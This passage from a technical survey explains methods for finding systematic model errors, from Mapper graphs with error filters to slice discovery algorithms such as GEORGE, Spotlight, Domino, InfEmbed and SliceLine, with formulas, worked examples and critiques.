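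D = maxₓ |F_group(x) − F_rest(x)|

F(x) is the share of heats in which the variable is no greater than x. Suppose 70% of the heats in a group contain at most five tonnes of some material, compared with 20% of all other heats. The gap at five tonnes is 0.5, so D is at least 0.5. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The statistic suits furnace data, where the variables have very different distributions, because it requires no assumption about their shape. However, it measures only the widest gap, so the team also plotted the distributions.

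Carlsson and colleagues ranked the variables by D and examined the top five for each group, with D values from 0.331 to 0.792. Two of the mill's seven categories of raw material, labeled C and D in the paper, were among the most distinctive variables in all four groups. The weights of these materials were already inputs to the network, so they concluded that it had modeled the materials' effect on energy use incorrectly.

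That conclusion gives engineers something specific to check, but the statistics don't prove it. All the top variables had p-values near zero, though even in the smallest group, any D statistic above about 0.13 would pass the team's threshold of 0.01. Mapper had also clustered the heats by 48 variables, including the weights of the raw materials, so the clusters will differ from the rest of the data in some of those variables whether or not the network makes mistakes on them. Materials C and D recurred in all four groups, which is better evidence, but it would be stronger if the team had shown that the two materials were less distinctive in groups with small errors.

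The groups also differed in "effective energy", the mill's estimate of how much energy the process puts to use. It was low in both overestimated groups and high in one of the underestimated ones. Some of this pattern would appear even if the groups had nothing else in common, because a model that explains only half the variation tends to overestimate heats that use little energy and underestimate heats that use a lot. The difference is therefore not independent support for the groups, even though the network hadn't used this variable.

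### Using the model's predictions as filters

Other researchers have also mapped a model's behaviour, but with different filters. In *Topological Interpretability for Deep-Learning* (2023), Spannaus, Hanson and colleagues applied Mapper to the internal features of text classifiers. One classifier used cancer pathology reports to predict, among other things, where in the body the cancer began. The researchers grouped the reports by their true label, the probability the classifier gave to that label and the similarity of their features. This is close to the filter used for the digits, so the graph separates well-classified reports from badly classified ones.

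But they mostly studied the well-classified regions. For each type of cancer, they looked for the words most typical of the nodes with over 97% accuracy. The top five for breast cancer were "absent", "htn" (short for hypertension), "individual", "obvious" and "marked", which are little help in understanding how the classifier recognises the disease.

Spannaus and colleagues repeated the analysis on messages from four internet discussion groups. The largest clusters contained messages that the classifier labelled accurately. Some messages about atheism and religion formed small separate pieces, which they described as likely to be misclassified because the two topics share so much vocabulary. They suggested using the same method to find wrong labels and systematic mistakes. However, the classifier was nearly 99% accurate on its training messages, so the 2,438 messages they analysed would have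 included only about 25 errors.

An error filter also needs the right answer for every input. Liu, Dey and Gleich avoid this in *Topological structure of complex predictions* (2022) by filtering on the probability the model gives each class. Ordinary Mapper works poorly with one filter per class. Saul and Arendt (2018), in *Machine Learning Explanations Topological Data Analysis*, point out that ten intervals for each of ten classes would require 10¹⁰ boxes, nearly all of them empty. When Liu and colleagues tried ordinary Mapper with these filters, most of the graphs broke into tiny fragments.

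Their alternative starts with a network that links each input to its nearest neighbours, and then divides it repeatedly:

1. Average each input's predicted probabilities with those of its neighbours, so that they change gradually across the network.
2. Take one piece of the network and find the class whose probability varies most within it.
3. Split that range of probabilities into two halves with a slight overlap. Each connected set of inputs within a half becomes a new piece.
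4. Repeat the splitting until every piece is small, then merge the tiniest pieces with their neighbours.
5. Draw a node for each piece and an edge between any two that share an input. Add extra edges to connect groups of nodes that would otherwise be isolated.

The result is called a Reeb network because it approximates a version of the Reeb graph for several filters at once. The averaging in the first step reduces the sharp jumps between neighbours that can break a Mapper graph into pieces. The extra edges added in the last step make the picture easier to read, but they join pieces that share no inputs, so they are weaker evidence of a connection than ordinary edges. The method can handle large datasets, and took just over seven hours to compare two models on 1.3 million photographs.

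Liu and colleagues also use the network to estimate where the model is wrong. Every training input starts with a weight of 1 on its own label, and these weights spread along the links for 10 or 20 steps. If 70% of the weight that reaches a new input belongs to the class the model predicted, the estimated error is 0.3. On an artificial spiral of 1,000 points in three classes, these estimates separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the model's own uncertainty. The team acknowledge that other methods can produce similar estimates, but argue that theirs is easier to justify to users, who can see on the map which training examples lie near a doubtful prediction.

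On real data, some of the suspicious regions turned out to contain bad labels, so an analyst who treated them as failures of the model would try to fix the model instead of the labels. One region in a set of photographs contained cars labelled "cassette player", perhaps because the pictures came from sale listings that mentioned the stereo. In a set of Amazon products, the model confused "Routers" with "Networking Products", which is unsurprising because a router is a networking product. A different model confused them too, so a better algorithm was unlikely to help much. The method also identified wrong diagnostic labels in a chest X-ray collection, with an AUC of 0.75.

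The analyst still has to search the picture by hand. The method has eight settings, and the team found that a wide range of values gave useful results. They left open how to choose the values or identify the regions worth examining automatically.

### Paths from one class to another

To see how a well-handled region turns into a confused one, Saul and Arendt followed what they called escape routes, the shortest paths through a Mapper graph from an input to a region dominated by another class. In their example, a leaf classifier labelled one chestnut leaf correctly but with low confidence, and the graph placed that leaf in two nodes with no other chestnuts. By looking at the leaves along each route, they got an idea of which changes in shape would change the classifier's answer.

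But the shortest path may be an accident, because removing a single shared input can turn a direct connection into a long detour. Arendt, Broussard and colleagues, in *Steinhaus Filtration and Stable Paths in the Mapper* (2025), therefore measure how much the nodes at either end of an edge overlap:

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here |A ∩ B| is the number of inputs in both nodes and |A ∪ B| is the number in at least one. If two nodes of 50 inputs share only one, the distance is 1 − 1/99, or about 0.99. If they share 25, it is 1 − 25/75, or about 0.67. A path's stability depends on its weakest edge, the one with the largest distance, so the most stable path is the one whose largest distance is smallest. This path is often much longer than the shortest path, and the algorithm returns a range of paths that trade length against stability.

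Arendt and colleagues tried this on a classifier of clothing photographs that confuses sneakers, sandals and ankle boots. Along a stable path of length 12, the shoes gradually became taller, from sneakers to ankle boots, and near the middle the two looked the same. This suggests a nameable attribute, high-topped sneakers, that an analyst could then test as an error slice.

Stability in this sense protects against an edge that depends on one or two inputs. It doesn't show that the path would reappear in a new sample or with different settings. The distances also depend on the cover, because neighbouring nodes share more inputs when the overlap is wider. The team used an overlap of 50%.

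### A commercial test on a language model

BluelightAI sells a data-analysis tool called Cobalt and has published its own demonstration of the tool on Gemma 2-2B, a small open language model from Google. The company tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions. The model had to choose between two answers to each question and was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

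Cobalt builds a topological graph of the questions and looks for regions where the model makes more errors than usual. According to BluelightAI's *The Cobalt Workspace*, the default graph comes from an embedding of the data, so the error may enter only when the software selects the regions. It returned five groups, with accuracies from 22% to 44%:

- questions about people who share a first name with someone more famous
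- questions about geography
- questions about laws and practices in different countries
- questions about pseudoscience, together with commonly misattributed quotations
- questions that confuse fact with opinion

The group at 22% was about names. One question, for example, describes a businessman called Bernie, and the right answer is Madoff, not Sanders. BluelightAI says the groups' error rates are good estimates for each type of question, but it calculated them from the same questions it had used to find the groups, and reports no test on new ones.

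The first group's low score is unlikely to be luck. The group contains at least 20 questions, and in a random set of 20 the model would get four or fewer right only about once in 40,000 tries. The weaker groups are less certain because the company doesn't give their sizes. If one of them also had 20 questions, the model would get nine or fewer right by chance about once in 27 tries, so a search through many regions would probably find such a group.

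A low score on these questions also may not reflect a general weakness. BluelightAI's *Using TDA and Sparse Autoencoders to Evaluate TruthfulQA* re-examined the groups and found that many of the questions followed a few templates. In the group about names, five questions were about people called Donald, five about people called Elon, and four about people called Hillary. Variations on one template provide much less evidence than the same number of independent questions. The model may do badly on questions about obscure people with famous first names, or only on questions worded this way.

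The second analysis also changed the descriptions of some groups. The group about laws and practices turned out to include many questions about money, and the one that already combined pseudoscience with quotations also had many about dreams. These groups have low coherence, so a person would struggle to predict which new questions belong to them. BluelightAI concluded that many of its findings were about the limits of TruthfulQA, and warned that training the model on these questions might not fix the underlying problem.

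### What the error filter adds

An error filter is useful mainly because it separates similar inputs on which the model fails in different ways. In the furnace data, ordinary clustering could put heats that the model overestimates by 2,000 kWh in the same cluster as heats it underestimates by 2,000 kWh. Their average error would be zero, and the cluster would look unremarkable. An error filter puts them in different nodes. It can also give a small group of failures its own node, when the average of a large cluster would have hidden them.

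The drawback is that high-error nodes will appear whether or not the failures have anything in common. For example, a model might get 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong at random. An error filter can put those 100 inputs in its top interval, and the clustering might then divide them into five groups of 20. Every group would have an error rate of 100%, and its members would resemble one another because the algorithm grouped them by similarity. If all 1,000 inputs were instead clustered by similarity alone, into groups of 50, most groups would have error rates between about 2% and 18%, and none would look like a serious failure.

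The error rate of such a node is misleading because the node leaves out similar inputs that the model got right. Their errors are low, so the filter places them elsewhere in the graph. To find out how often the model fails on this kind of input, the analyst has to define the group without using the error, then count both the failures and the successes in it.

The correction classifiers in *Fibers of Failure* partly do this, because they have to identify members of a failure mode without access to the error. If the failure modes were due to chance, the classifiers would pick up many inputs that the model already predicts well, and the correction would help little. It helped considerably on the digits, even after allowing for the reused images. On the furnace data, the four groups chosen for inspection had average errors of more than 2,000 kWh, but correcting the predictions for later heats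 with classifiers trained on all the groups removed only about 12% of the variance in the error.

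## How do slice discovery methods search an embedding for errors?

With Mapper, an analyst has to find the failure modes in a graph, whereas a slice discovery method picks out candidate error slices automatically. It searches an embedding for groups of inputs that lie close together and have frequent errors. The method uses closeness as a proxy for a shared attribute, because it can measure distances but can't determine whether a person could name what the inputs have in common.

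*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of these methods as three choices. The designer first picks an embedding, which may come from the model under test or from another network. They may then reduce the number of dimensions, since clustering is usually easier in fewer. Finally, they decide what shape a group can have. Of the six methods the paper lists, four use bell-shaped clouds, one uses a linear boundary and one uses a decision tree. The methods also differ in how they use the model's errors in the search, which affects how to interpret a group's error rate.

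A slice discovery method produces a slicing function, a rule for deciding whether a new input belongs to a slice. Developers usually fit the rule to labelled examples outside the training set.

### GEORGE: clusters within each class

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced GEORGE, which groups inputs by similarity and compares their error rates afterwards. It has four steps:

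1. Train a network on the broad classes, and use the activations of its last hidden layer as the embedding.
2. Reduce the embedding to one or two dimensions. One option is UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The other is to keep only the "loss component", which measures how far an input lies to one side or the other of the model's decision boundary.
3. Fit Gaussian mixtures with 2 to 10 clusters to each class separately, and keep the number of clusters with the highest silhouette coefficient.
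4. Split every cluster into five, and keep any piece that is more distinct than before and not too small. (GEORGE skips this step if the embedding has only one dimension.)

Sohoni and colleagues added the last step because ordinary clustering often missed small clusters, which were frequently the rare subclasses that the model handled badly. They then retrained the model to do better on its worst cluster, but the clusters are useful for finding failures even without retraining.

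One test of GEORGE used a network trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The network's overall AUC was 0.957, but 48% of the benign photographs contained a brightly coloured patch that made them easy to classify. GEORGE separated the photographs with patches from those without. In 70% of runs it also found a cluster without patches in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The researchers hadn't listed biopsies as a subclass beforehand. The network's AUC was 0.922 for telling malignant lesions from benign ones without a patch, and 0.875 for telling them from benign ones that had needed a biopsy.

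When GEORGE uses UMAP, it doesn't directly use the model's errors to form clusters, so it separates inputs by their largest differences. For instance, it often divided the skin photographs by the colour of the patch, which doesn't necessarily affect the model's accuracy. GEORGE also clusters each class separately, so it can't return a slice that spans several classes.

### Spotlight: a region with high average loss

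d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for errors directly. Their algorithm places a round region, the spotlight, in the embedding and moves it to where the model's average loss is highest. Inputs near the centre count for more:

kᵢ = max(0, 1 − τ‖zᵢ − c‖²)

Here kᵢ is the weight of input i, zᵢ is its embedding, c is the centre of the spotlight, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If τ is 0.25, an input at the centre has weight 1, an input at distance 1 has weight 0.75, and any input at distance 2 or more has weight 0. The algorithm chooses c and τ to

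maximise Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S

where ℓᵢ is the loss on input i and S is a minimum size. Without S, the spotlight could shrink onto the single input with the largest loss. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. They couldn't see a common theme in the smallest spotlights, and the largest were too mixed, so they settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data.

The spotlight starts by covering the whole dataset and gradually shrinks. To find a second region, the algorithm lowers the loss of each input in the first region in proportion to the input's weight, then searches again.

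In a sample of 20,000 Amazon reviews, the first spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which a model trained only on English sentences consistently classified as negative. The individual reviews with the highest losses were much less informative, since nearly all of them had the wrong label. One called the CD a waste of money but had a rating of four or five stars. Spotlights can also span classes. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, one spotlight contained many kinds of tools that an image classifier had trouble telling apart.

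A spotlight's minimum size can cause the search to miss small slices. Suppose a slice contains 0.5% of the data and the model gets 60% of it wrong, while the error rate among nearby inputs is 2%. If the spotlight must cover at least 2% of the data, it has to include about three nearby inputs for every member of the slice, so its error rate falls to about 16.5%. A larger region with an error rate of 20% would score higher.

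The spotlight also has the same width in every direction, so it fits a long, narrow slice badly. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives, so one spotlight can contain both.

### PlaneSpot: a flat map plus confidence

Plumb and colleagues' PlaneSpot works on one class at a time. It compresses the model's activations to two dimensions with scvis and rescales both coordinates to the range 0 to 1. It then adds a third coordinate, the model's confidence in the true class multiplied by a weight w, and fits a Gaussian mixture to all three. It chooses the number of clusters using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises extra parameters.

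PlaneSpot clusters points that have only three coordinates, one of which is the model's confidence, so confidence affects the clusters more than it would in a full embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried appending the loss to a full embedding and found that standard clustering often still missed the error slices, probably because the other dimensions outweighed it.

PlaneSpot ranks its clusters by their error rate times their number of errors. A cluster of 20 inputs with 10 errors scores 0.5 × 10 = 5. A cluster of 100 inputs with 20 errors scores 4, and so does a cluster of four inputs that are all wrong. The ranking therefore favours fairly large clusters with high error rates.

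Reducing the embedding to fewer dimensions can put dissimilar inputs close together. A high w has the same drawback as an error filter in Mapper, because it separates the model's mistakes from similar inputs that the model got right.

### Domino: a mixture that includes the errors

Domino works in three stages: it embeds the inputs, divides them into slices and describes each slice in words.

The embedding comes from two networks, one for inputs and one for text, trained together on matching pairs, such as photographs and captions, so that the two items in a pair have similar embeddings. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, which was trained on 400 million such pairs. For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own networks, using doctors' reports as the text. They reasoned that text describes things people notice, so an embedding learned partly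 from text should place inputs that share a nameable attribute close together. If the embedding has more than about 256 dimensions, Domino reduces it to 128 with principal component analysis.

To form slices, Domino extends the Gaussian mixture to take account of each input's true label y and the model's prediction ŷ. It chooses the slices that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼNⱼ(zᵢ) [pⱼ(yᵢ) qⱼ(ŷᵢ)]^γ

As in an ordinary mixture, πⱼ is the size of slice j and Nⱼ(zᵢ) is its density at the embedding zᵢ. The terms pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of slice j with each label and each prediction. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. An input's membership of slice j is slice j's term in the inner sum divided by the whole inner sum.

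Suppose an X-ray shows a collapsed lung that the model missed, and two equally large components, A and B, compete for it. In both, 90% of the X-rays show a collapsed lung. The model calls 90% of the X-rays in A negative, but only 10% of those in B. This combination of label and prediction therefore has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in A and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in B, so A fits the observed error 9 times better. But B fits the embedding 20 times better. The odds for A are 9^γ to 20:

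| γ | Odds for A | Membership of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| 1 | 9 to 20 | 31% |
| 2 | 81 to 20 | 80% |
| 10 | about 174 million to 1 | almost 100% |

At γ = 1 the X-ray mostly belongs with the inputs it resembles, and at γ = 2 it mostly belongs with the other misses.

Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10, which looks extreme in this example but less so in 128 dimensions. Domino multiplies the densities for the separate dimensions together, so small differences compound quickly. If B fits each of the 128 dimensions just 20% better than A, it fits the whole embedding about 14 billion times better, which outweighs even 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion).

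They advise lowering γ when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the slices contain too few errors. Analysts can therefore adjust γ until the slices look convincing, and a similar freedom makes Mapper graphs hard to trust.

Domino fits 25 components, but an analyst won't need most of them, because the mixture describes the model's successes as well as its failures. It returns the components with the largest total gap between each class's share of the labels and its share of the predictions, Σ |qⱼ(c) − pⱼ(c)| over the classes c. This score can miss a serious failure. A component with 50 false positives and 50 false negatives would have a gap of zero, because half its labels and half its predictions would be positive, even though the model got every input wrong. Domino makes such components less likely by starting each one with almost all its inputs from one combination of true label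 and prediction, such as false negatives. As a result, its slices tend to contain a single type of error, unlike Spotlight's.

To describe a slice, Domino searches a long list of phrases:

1. Embed every phrase with the text network. For ImageNet, the phrases combine "a photo of" with each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For X-rays, they come from doctors' reports.
2. Average the embeddings of the slice's members, giving more weight to those that belong to it more strongly.
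3. Subtract the average embedding of the slice's most common class.
4. Return the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. (A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products.)

Without the subtraction, the best phrase would often just name the class. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for how much an image resembles a car and one for how old its subject looks. A slice of vintage cars averages (0.8, 0.6), and cars in general average (0.8, 0.1). If "car" has the embedding (1, 0) and "antique" has (0, 1), then "car" scores 0.8 against the slice's average and "antique" scores 0.6. Subtracting the class average leaves (0, 0.5), so "car" scores 0 and "antique" scores 0.5.

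Domino can describe a slice only with phrases from the list, and it returns the best match even when the slice's members have nothing in common. The phrase describes how the slice differs from its class on average, which may not be the reason for the errors.

Domino needs only predictions from the model, so analysts can use it without access to the model's internal activations. But the model must predict classes, and Domino also needs either a suitable pair of embedding networks or enough paired data to train such a pair.

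### Influence embeddings: errors with the same source

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, define coherence differently, requiring the mistakes in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason". They look for that reason in the training data with InfEmbed, a method that groups test inputs whose predictions depend on the same training examples.

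It relies on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test input z would change if developers removed a training example z′ and retrained the model:

I(z′, z) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The gradient g(z) measures how the loss on z responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the three terms can be multiplied. Calculating the influence of every training example gives a list that could serve as an explanation of the prediction. But the list would be as long as the training set, and H is far too large to write out for most networks.

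Wang and colleagues therefore approximate H⁻¹ by MD⁻¹Mᵀ, where M has relatively few columns and D is a small diagonal matrix. They define the influence embedding as

e(z) = D^(−1/2) Mᵀ g(z)

The dot product of the influence embeddings e(z′) and e(z) equals the approximate influence of z′ on z. Test inputs with similar influence embeddings provably have similar lists of influences. The only remaining step is to run k-means on the embeddings.

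The formula is easier to interpret if only the last layer of the network counts. Leaving H aside, two inputs then tend to fall in the same cluster when this product is large:

(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × (x·x′)

Here x is an input's last-layer features, p is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes, and y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1 to a collapsed lung that is present. Its y − p is (0.9, −0.9). For two such misses, the first factor is 1.62. For a miss and a collapsed lung that the model detected with a probability of 0.9, it is 0.18. For a miss and an equally confident false alarm, it is −1.62. So if their features are similar, the formula strongly favors grouping two misses together and separating a miss from a false alarm. It needs no setting like γ to balance errors against similarity.

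Analysts who don't know how many clusters to ask for can use a variant, InfEmbed-Rule. They specify a maximum accuracy and a minimum size, and the algorithm keeps splitting clusters until it finds some that qualify or the clusters become too small. Each extra split also makes it more likely that a group will meet the rule by chance.

InfEmbed requires the model's parameters and its training data, so outsiders usually can't run it on a commercial model. Its definition of coherence also doesn't guarantee that a person could name each slice. InfEmbed may put two different kinds of input in one cluster if the same training examples mislead the model about both, and it may split elderly patients into two clusters if the model fails on them for two unrelated reasons.

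### Manifold compactness: a slice on a neighbour graph

A bell-shaped cloud or a k-means cluster is a poor fit for a slice that follows a curve through the embedding. Yu and colleagues avoid such shapes by working on a graph. They assume that the data lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the embedding. To approximate it, they link each input to its ten nearest neighbours. They then measure how closely a slice S holds together:

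MC(S) = (1/|S|) Σ qᵢⱼ, over all i and j in S

Here |S| is the number of inputs in the slice, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if input j is one of input i's ten nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. Manifold compactness is therefore the number of a member's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the slice, averaged over all members.

Their algorithm, MCSD, looks for a slice that has both a high loss and many internal links. It gives every input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves

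maximise Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σ wᵢ ≤ αn

where n is the number of inputs, α is the largest share of them that the slice can contain, and λ sets the value of a link. The inputs with the highest weights form the slice.

Suppose the algorithm has to choose between two groups of three inputs. The first contains three mistakes, each with a loss of 1, and no links between them. The second contains two such mistakes and a correct answer with a loss of 0, all neighbours of one another, which makes six links if each direction counts. The first group scores 3 at any λ. At λ = 1 the second scores 2 + 6 = 8, so the algorithm chooses it. At λ = 0.1 the second scores only 2 + 0.6 = 2.6, so the algorithm chooses the first.

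The same trade-off appeared when Yu and colleagues tested a hair-colour classifier on celebrity photographs. Overall, it was right on 76.4% of blond people. With λ = 0, the slice had an accuracy of 27.8% and a compactness of 2.94. With λ = 2, accuracy was slightly higher at 33.8%, but compactness rose to 8.09, and all the sampled photographs showed men.

To find another slice, the analyst removes the first one and runs the algorithm again. Because MCSD needs only a loss for each input, it also works for tasks other than classification. In traffic photographs, it found slices of pedestrians and traffic lights at night on which an object detector did badly.

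Yu and colleagues support their compactness measure by comparing broad and narrow groups of faces. Compactness always rose when they narrowed a group by hair colour or sex. Variance, which measures the spread of the embeddings, should have fallen but sometimes rose, for example from 36.2 for all blond people to 39.6 for blond men. The rise in compactness is evidence that neighbours tend to share those attributes, but it doesn't show that every compact slice has an attribute a person could name.

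Each node in Mapper's graph is a cluster of inputs, and the graph is the result. MCSD, Yu and colleagues' method, instead makes each input a node and uses the links only to score possible slices. An error filter affects the shape of a Mapper graph, but MCSD builds its graph without using the errors, so an input the model got wrong stays linked to similar inputs it got right. The inputs it got right can join the slice if they add enough links.

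However, a slice from MCSD doesn't have to be connected, unlike a Mapper failure mode. If two unrelated groups have 50 inputs each, and each input's ten neighbours are in its own group, the two groups together have a compactness of 10. A single group of 100 inputs that contains all their neighbours has the same compactness. MCSD could therefore return two different failures as one slice.

MCSD also always selects as many inputs as α allows, because losses and links are never negative and so adding an input can't lower the score. If α is 5% but the real error slice contains 2% of the data, the algorithm adds other inputs to reach 5%. It also returns a slice when the model has no coherent failure.

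### What the embedding leaves out

None of these methods can recover an attribute that the embedding doesn't record. If the embeddings of X-rays with and without a drain had the same distribution, any rule based on the embedding would select the same share of each. A method that also uses labels and predictions could still collect the collapsed lungs that the model missed, many of which would have no drain. But it couldn't separate the misses caused by the absence of a drain from those with other causes.

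Sohoni and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem when the embedding consists of the features the model uses to make its final decision. If two subclasses of the same class have identical features, the model must be equally accurate on both, so a gap in accuracy implies a difference in the features. For example, if a model is right on 98% of one subclass and 60% of another, the region where it answers correctly contains 98% of the first and 60% of the second, so the two distributions must differ by at least 38 percentage points.

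The argument is sound, but it shows only that some difference exists. The two subclasses may still overlap so much that clustering can't separate them. The argument also doesn't apply to features from another network, and reducing the features to two dimensions can remove the difference.

d'Eon and colleagues are more pessimistic about models that rely on a misleading correlation. They give the example of Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which 95% of water-birds have water behind them and 95% of land-birds have land. A model that looks mainly at the background will have features that describe mainly the background, so they expect that a spotlight couldn't do much to separate the types of bird.

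These two views are compatible. Among water-birds alone, the few with land behind them stand out, so a method that clusters each class separately has a chance of finding them. In the whole dataset, they lie among many more land-birds on land, which the model usually gets right, so a spotlight on that region would have a low average loss. GEORGE partly succeeded in finding them. One cluster contained about 91% of the water-birds on land, although they made up only about 19% of the cluster. But GEORGE used only the loss component, which, as Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge, amounts to picking out the inputs the model got wrong or nearly wrong.

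A separate network may separate attributes that the model's own features blur together, but it can lose others. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered celebrity photographs with the model's own features, blond men made up only about 14% of the cluster that best matched them. They made up 93% when the features came from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large set of images. BiT did worse than the model's own features on the other three datasets, and in a set of handwritten digits it never gave the rare 8s a cluster of their own. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the model's own features were most competitive when the failure came from a misleading correlation, presumably because the model has to represent a feature to rely on it. They also warn that using networks trained on images and text from the web may make it harder to find errors on some groups of people.

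For some tasks, it isn't clear which embedding to use. d'Eon and colleagues tested a model that answers questions about a passage. It produces a separate list of numbers for each word rather than one for the whole example, so they used the list for a marker at the start of the text. The spotlights found two difficult topics, packet switching and civil disobedience, but showed little structure beyond that. They caution that finding nothing doesn't prove a model has no systematic errors, since the embedding may not capture them or a person may overlook the pattern.

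Choosing the embedding automatically is also difficult. The silhouette coefficient was lower for BiT than for the model's own features on every dataset. BiT worked far better on the celebrity photographs, so GEORGE would have chosen the wrong embedding for them. Sohoni and colleagues suggest labelling the subclasses in a small sample and keeping the embedding whose clusters match them best, but this requires someone to know which attributes to label.

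## Can the search start from attributes that people can name?

Methods that search an embedding find a group first, and its description then comes from a person or a phrase list like Domino's. The analyst can instead start by describing every input with named attributes, then look for combinations of attributes with high error. Each candidate slice then has a description from the start, such as "women wearing hats". *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) calls the two orders "slice-then-tag" and "tag-then-slice".

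### Tables, where the attributes are already columns

Starting from named attributes is easiest with a table, because the columns are the attributes. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for this called Slice Finder. It defines a slice as the set of rows that meet one or more conditions, such as "country = Germany and sex = male", and divides numeric columns, such as age, into ranges. Chung and colleagues prefer slices with few conditions because people understand them more easily.

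Their main example is a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year:

| Group | People | Average loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Professional occupations | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

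The loss would be 0 for a perfect model and about 0.69 for one that always gave both answers a probability of one half. The effect size is the difference between the average loss in the slice and the average loss in the rest of the data, divided by a typical standard deviation of the losses. Professionals have a higher loss than men but a smaller effect size, because men are compared with women, whose loss is very low, while professionals are compared with everyone else, whose loss is about 0.33.

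Slice Finder reports a slice if its effect size reaches a threshold and the gap is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. It checks single conditions first, and adds a second condition only to slices that haven't qualified. The top five slices in the census data were married people, husbands, wives, and two groups that each shared an exact amount of capital gains. The 12,463 husbands and 1,406 wives must largely be the same people as the 14,065 in the married group, so the list contains fewer than five separate findings. A high loss may also mean only that a group's incomes are hard to predict from the available columns.

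The tool can instead use a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two. But the branches can't overlap, and they can become very specific. One of the tree's top five slices had four conditions and contained seven people.

*SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) criticizes Slice Finder for not extending a slice that already qualifies. If "men" qualifies, Slice Finder never reaches "men over 60", even if the model does far worse on them. SliceLine instead searches for the highest-scoring slices among all allowed combinations.

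### Keeping the search feasible

The difficulty is the number of ways to combine attributes. Twenty yes-or-no attributes form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and each pair gives four combinations of answers, so there are 760 slices with two conditions. In general, m such attributes give C(m, k) × 2ᵏ slices with k conditions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes from m.

| Conditions | Slices from 20 yes-or-no attributes |
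|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 760 |
| 3 | 9,120 |
| 4 | 77,520 |
| Any number | About 3.5 billion |

SliceLine skips most of these combinations because adding a condition never increases the number of rows or errors. If "over 60" covers too few rows, so does "over 60 and male", and the algorithm can drop every combination that includes "over 60". By default, a slice must contain at least 1% of the rows, and never fewer than 32.

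The average error doesn't behave so conveniently. It can rise when a condition is added, because the condition may remove mostly correct answers. Sagadeeva and Boehm therefore work out the best score that any extension of a slice could reach. Their score is

score = α(e_S / e − 1) − (1 − α)(n / |S| − 1)

Here e_S is the average error in the slice, e is the average error overall, n is the number of rows in the dataset and |S| is the number in the slice. The setting α determines how much error counts relative to size. It must be above 0.5, because otherwise a slice would need to contain more errors than the whole dataset to score above zero. Most of the experiments use 0.95.

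For example, in a table of 10,000 rows with 500 errors, a condition that covers 400 rows and 12 of the errors scores −1.58 at α = 0.95. No extension of it can have more than 12 errors, and a smaller slice with 12 or fewer errors would score even lower, so SliceLine can drop all the extensions without looking at the data again. One of them might contain all 12 errors in only 100 rows, an error rate of 12% against 5% overall, but it would score −3.62. The pruning discards no high-scoring slices, but the score favours large ones. At this setting, a slice needs more than about 5% of all the errors to score above zero, and a slice with 5% of the rows needs more than twice the average error to do so.

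Pruning works very well on some data. Sagadeeva and Boehm searched an advertising dataset with 192 million rows and about 75.6 million distinct column values. Only 209 of those values covered enough rows, and a cluster of computers searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes. However, the 1% rule excluded any group of fewer than about 1.9 million rows. On three other datasets, they had to stop the search at three or four conditions. Two of these had strongly correlated columns, so many long combinations still covered a lot of rows. In the third, thousands of single conditions covered enough rows to qualify.

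### HiBug2: a model writes the columns

Photographs have no columns, so someone or something has to create them. HiBug2 uses GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, in a version that can also read images. It has five steps:

1. Generate attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. GPT compares pairs of images from the dataset and lists how they differ. It also suggests attributes that could make the task difficult, such as features that blur the line between two similar classes.
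2. Fix a list of possible tags for each attribute. "Is the object occluded?" gets yes or no, while "object colour" gets a list of colours.
3. Give every image one tag for each attribute, with "not visible" as an option where needed.
4. Enumerate combinations of tags, starting with single tags, and drop any combination with fewer than ten images. A combination of three tags becomes a candidate only if shorter combinations that it extends have survived.
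5. Remove any slice on which the model does better than on a broader slice that contains it, because the extra tag doesn't help to explain the failure.

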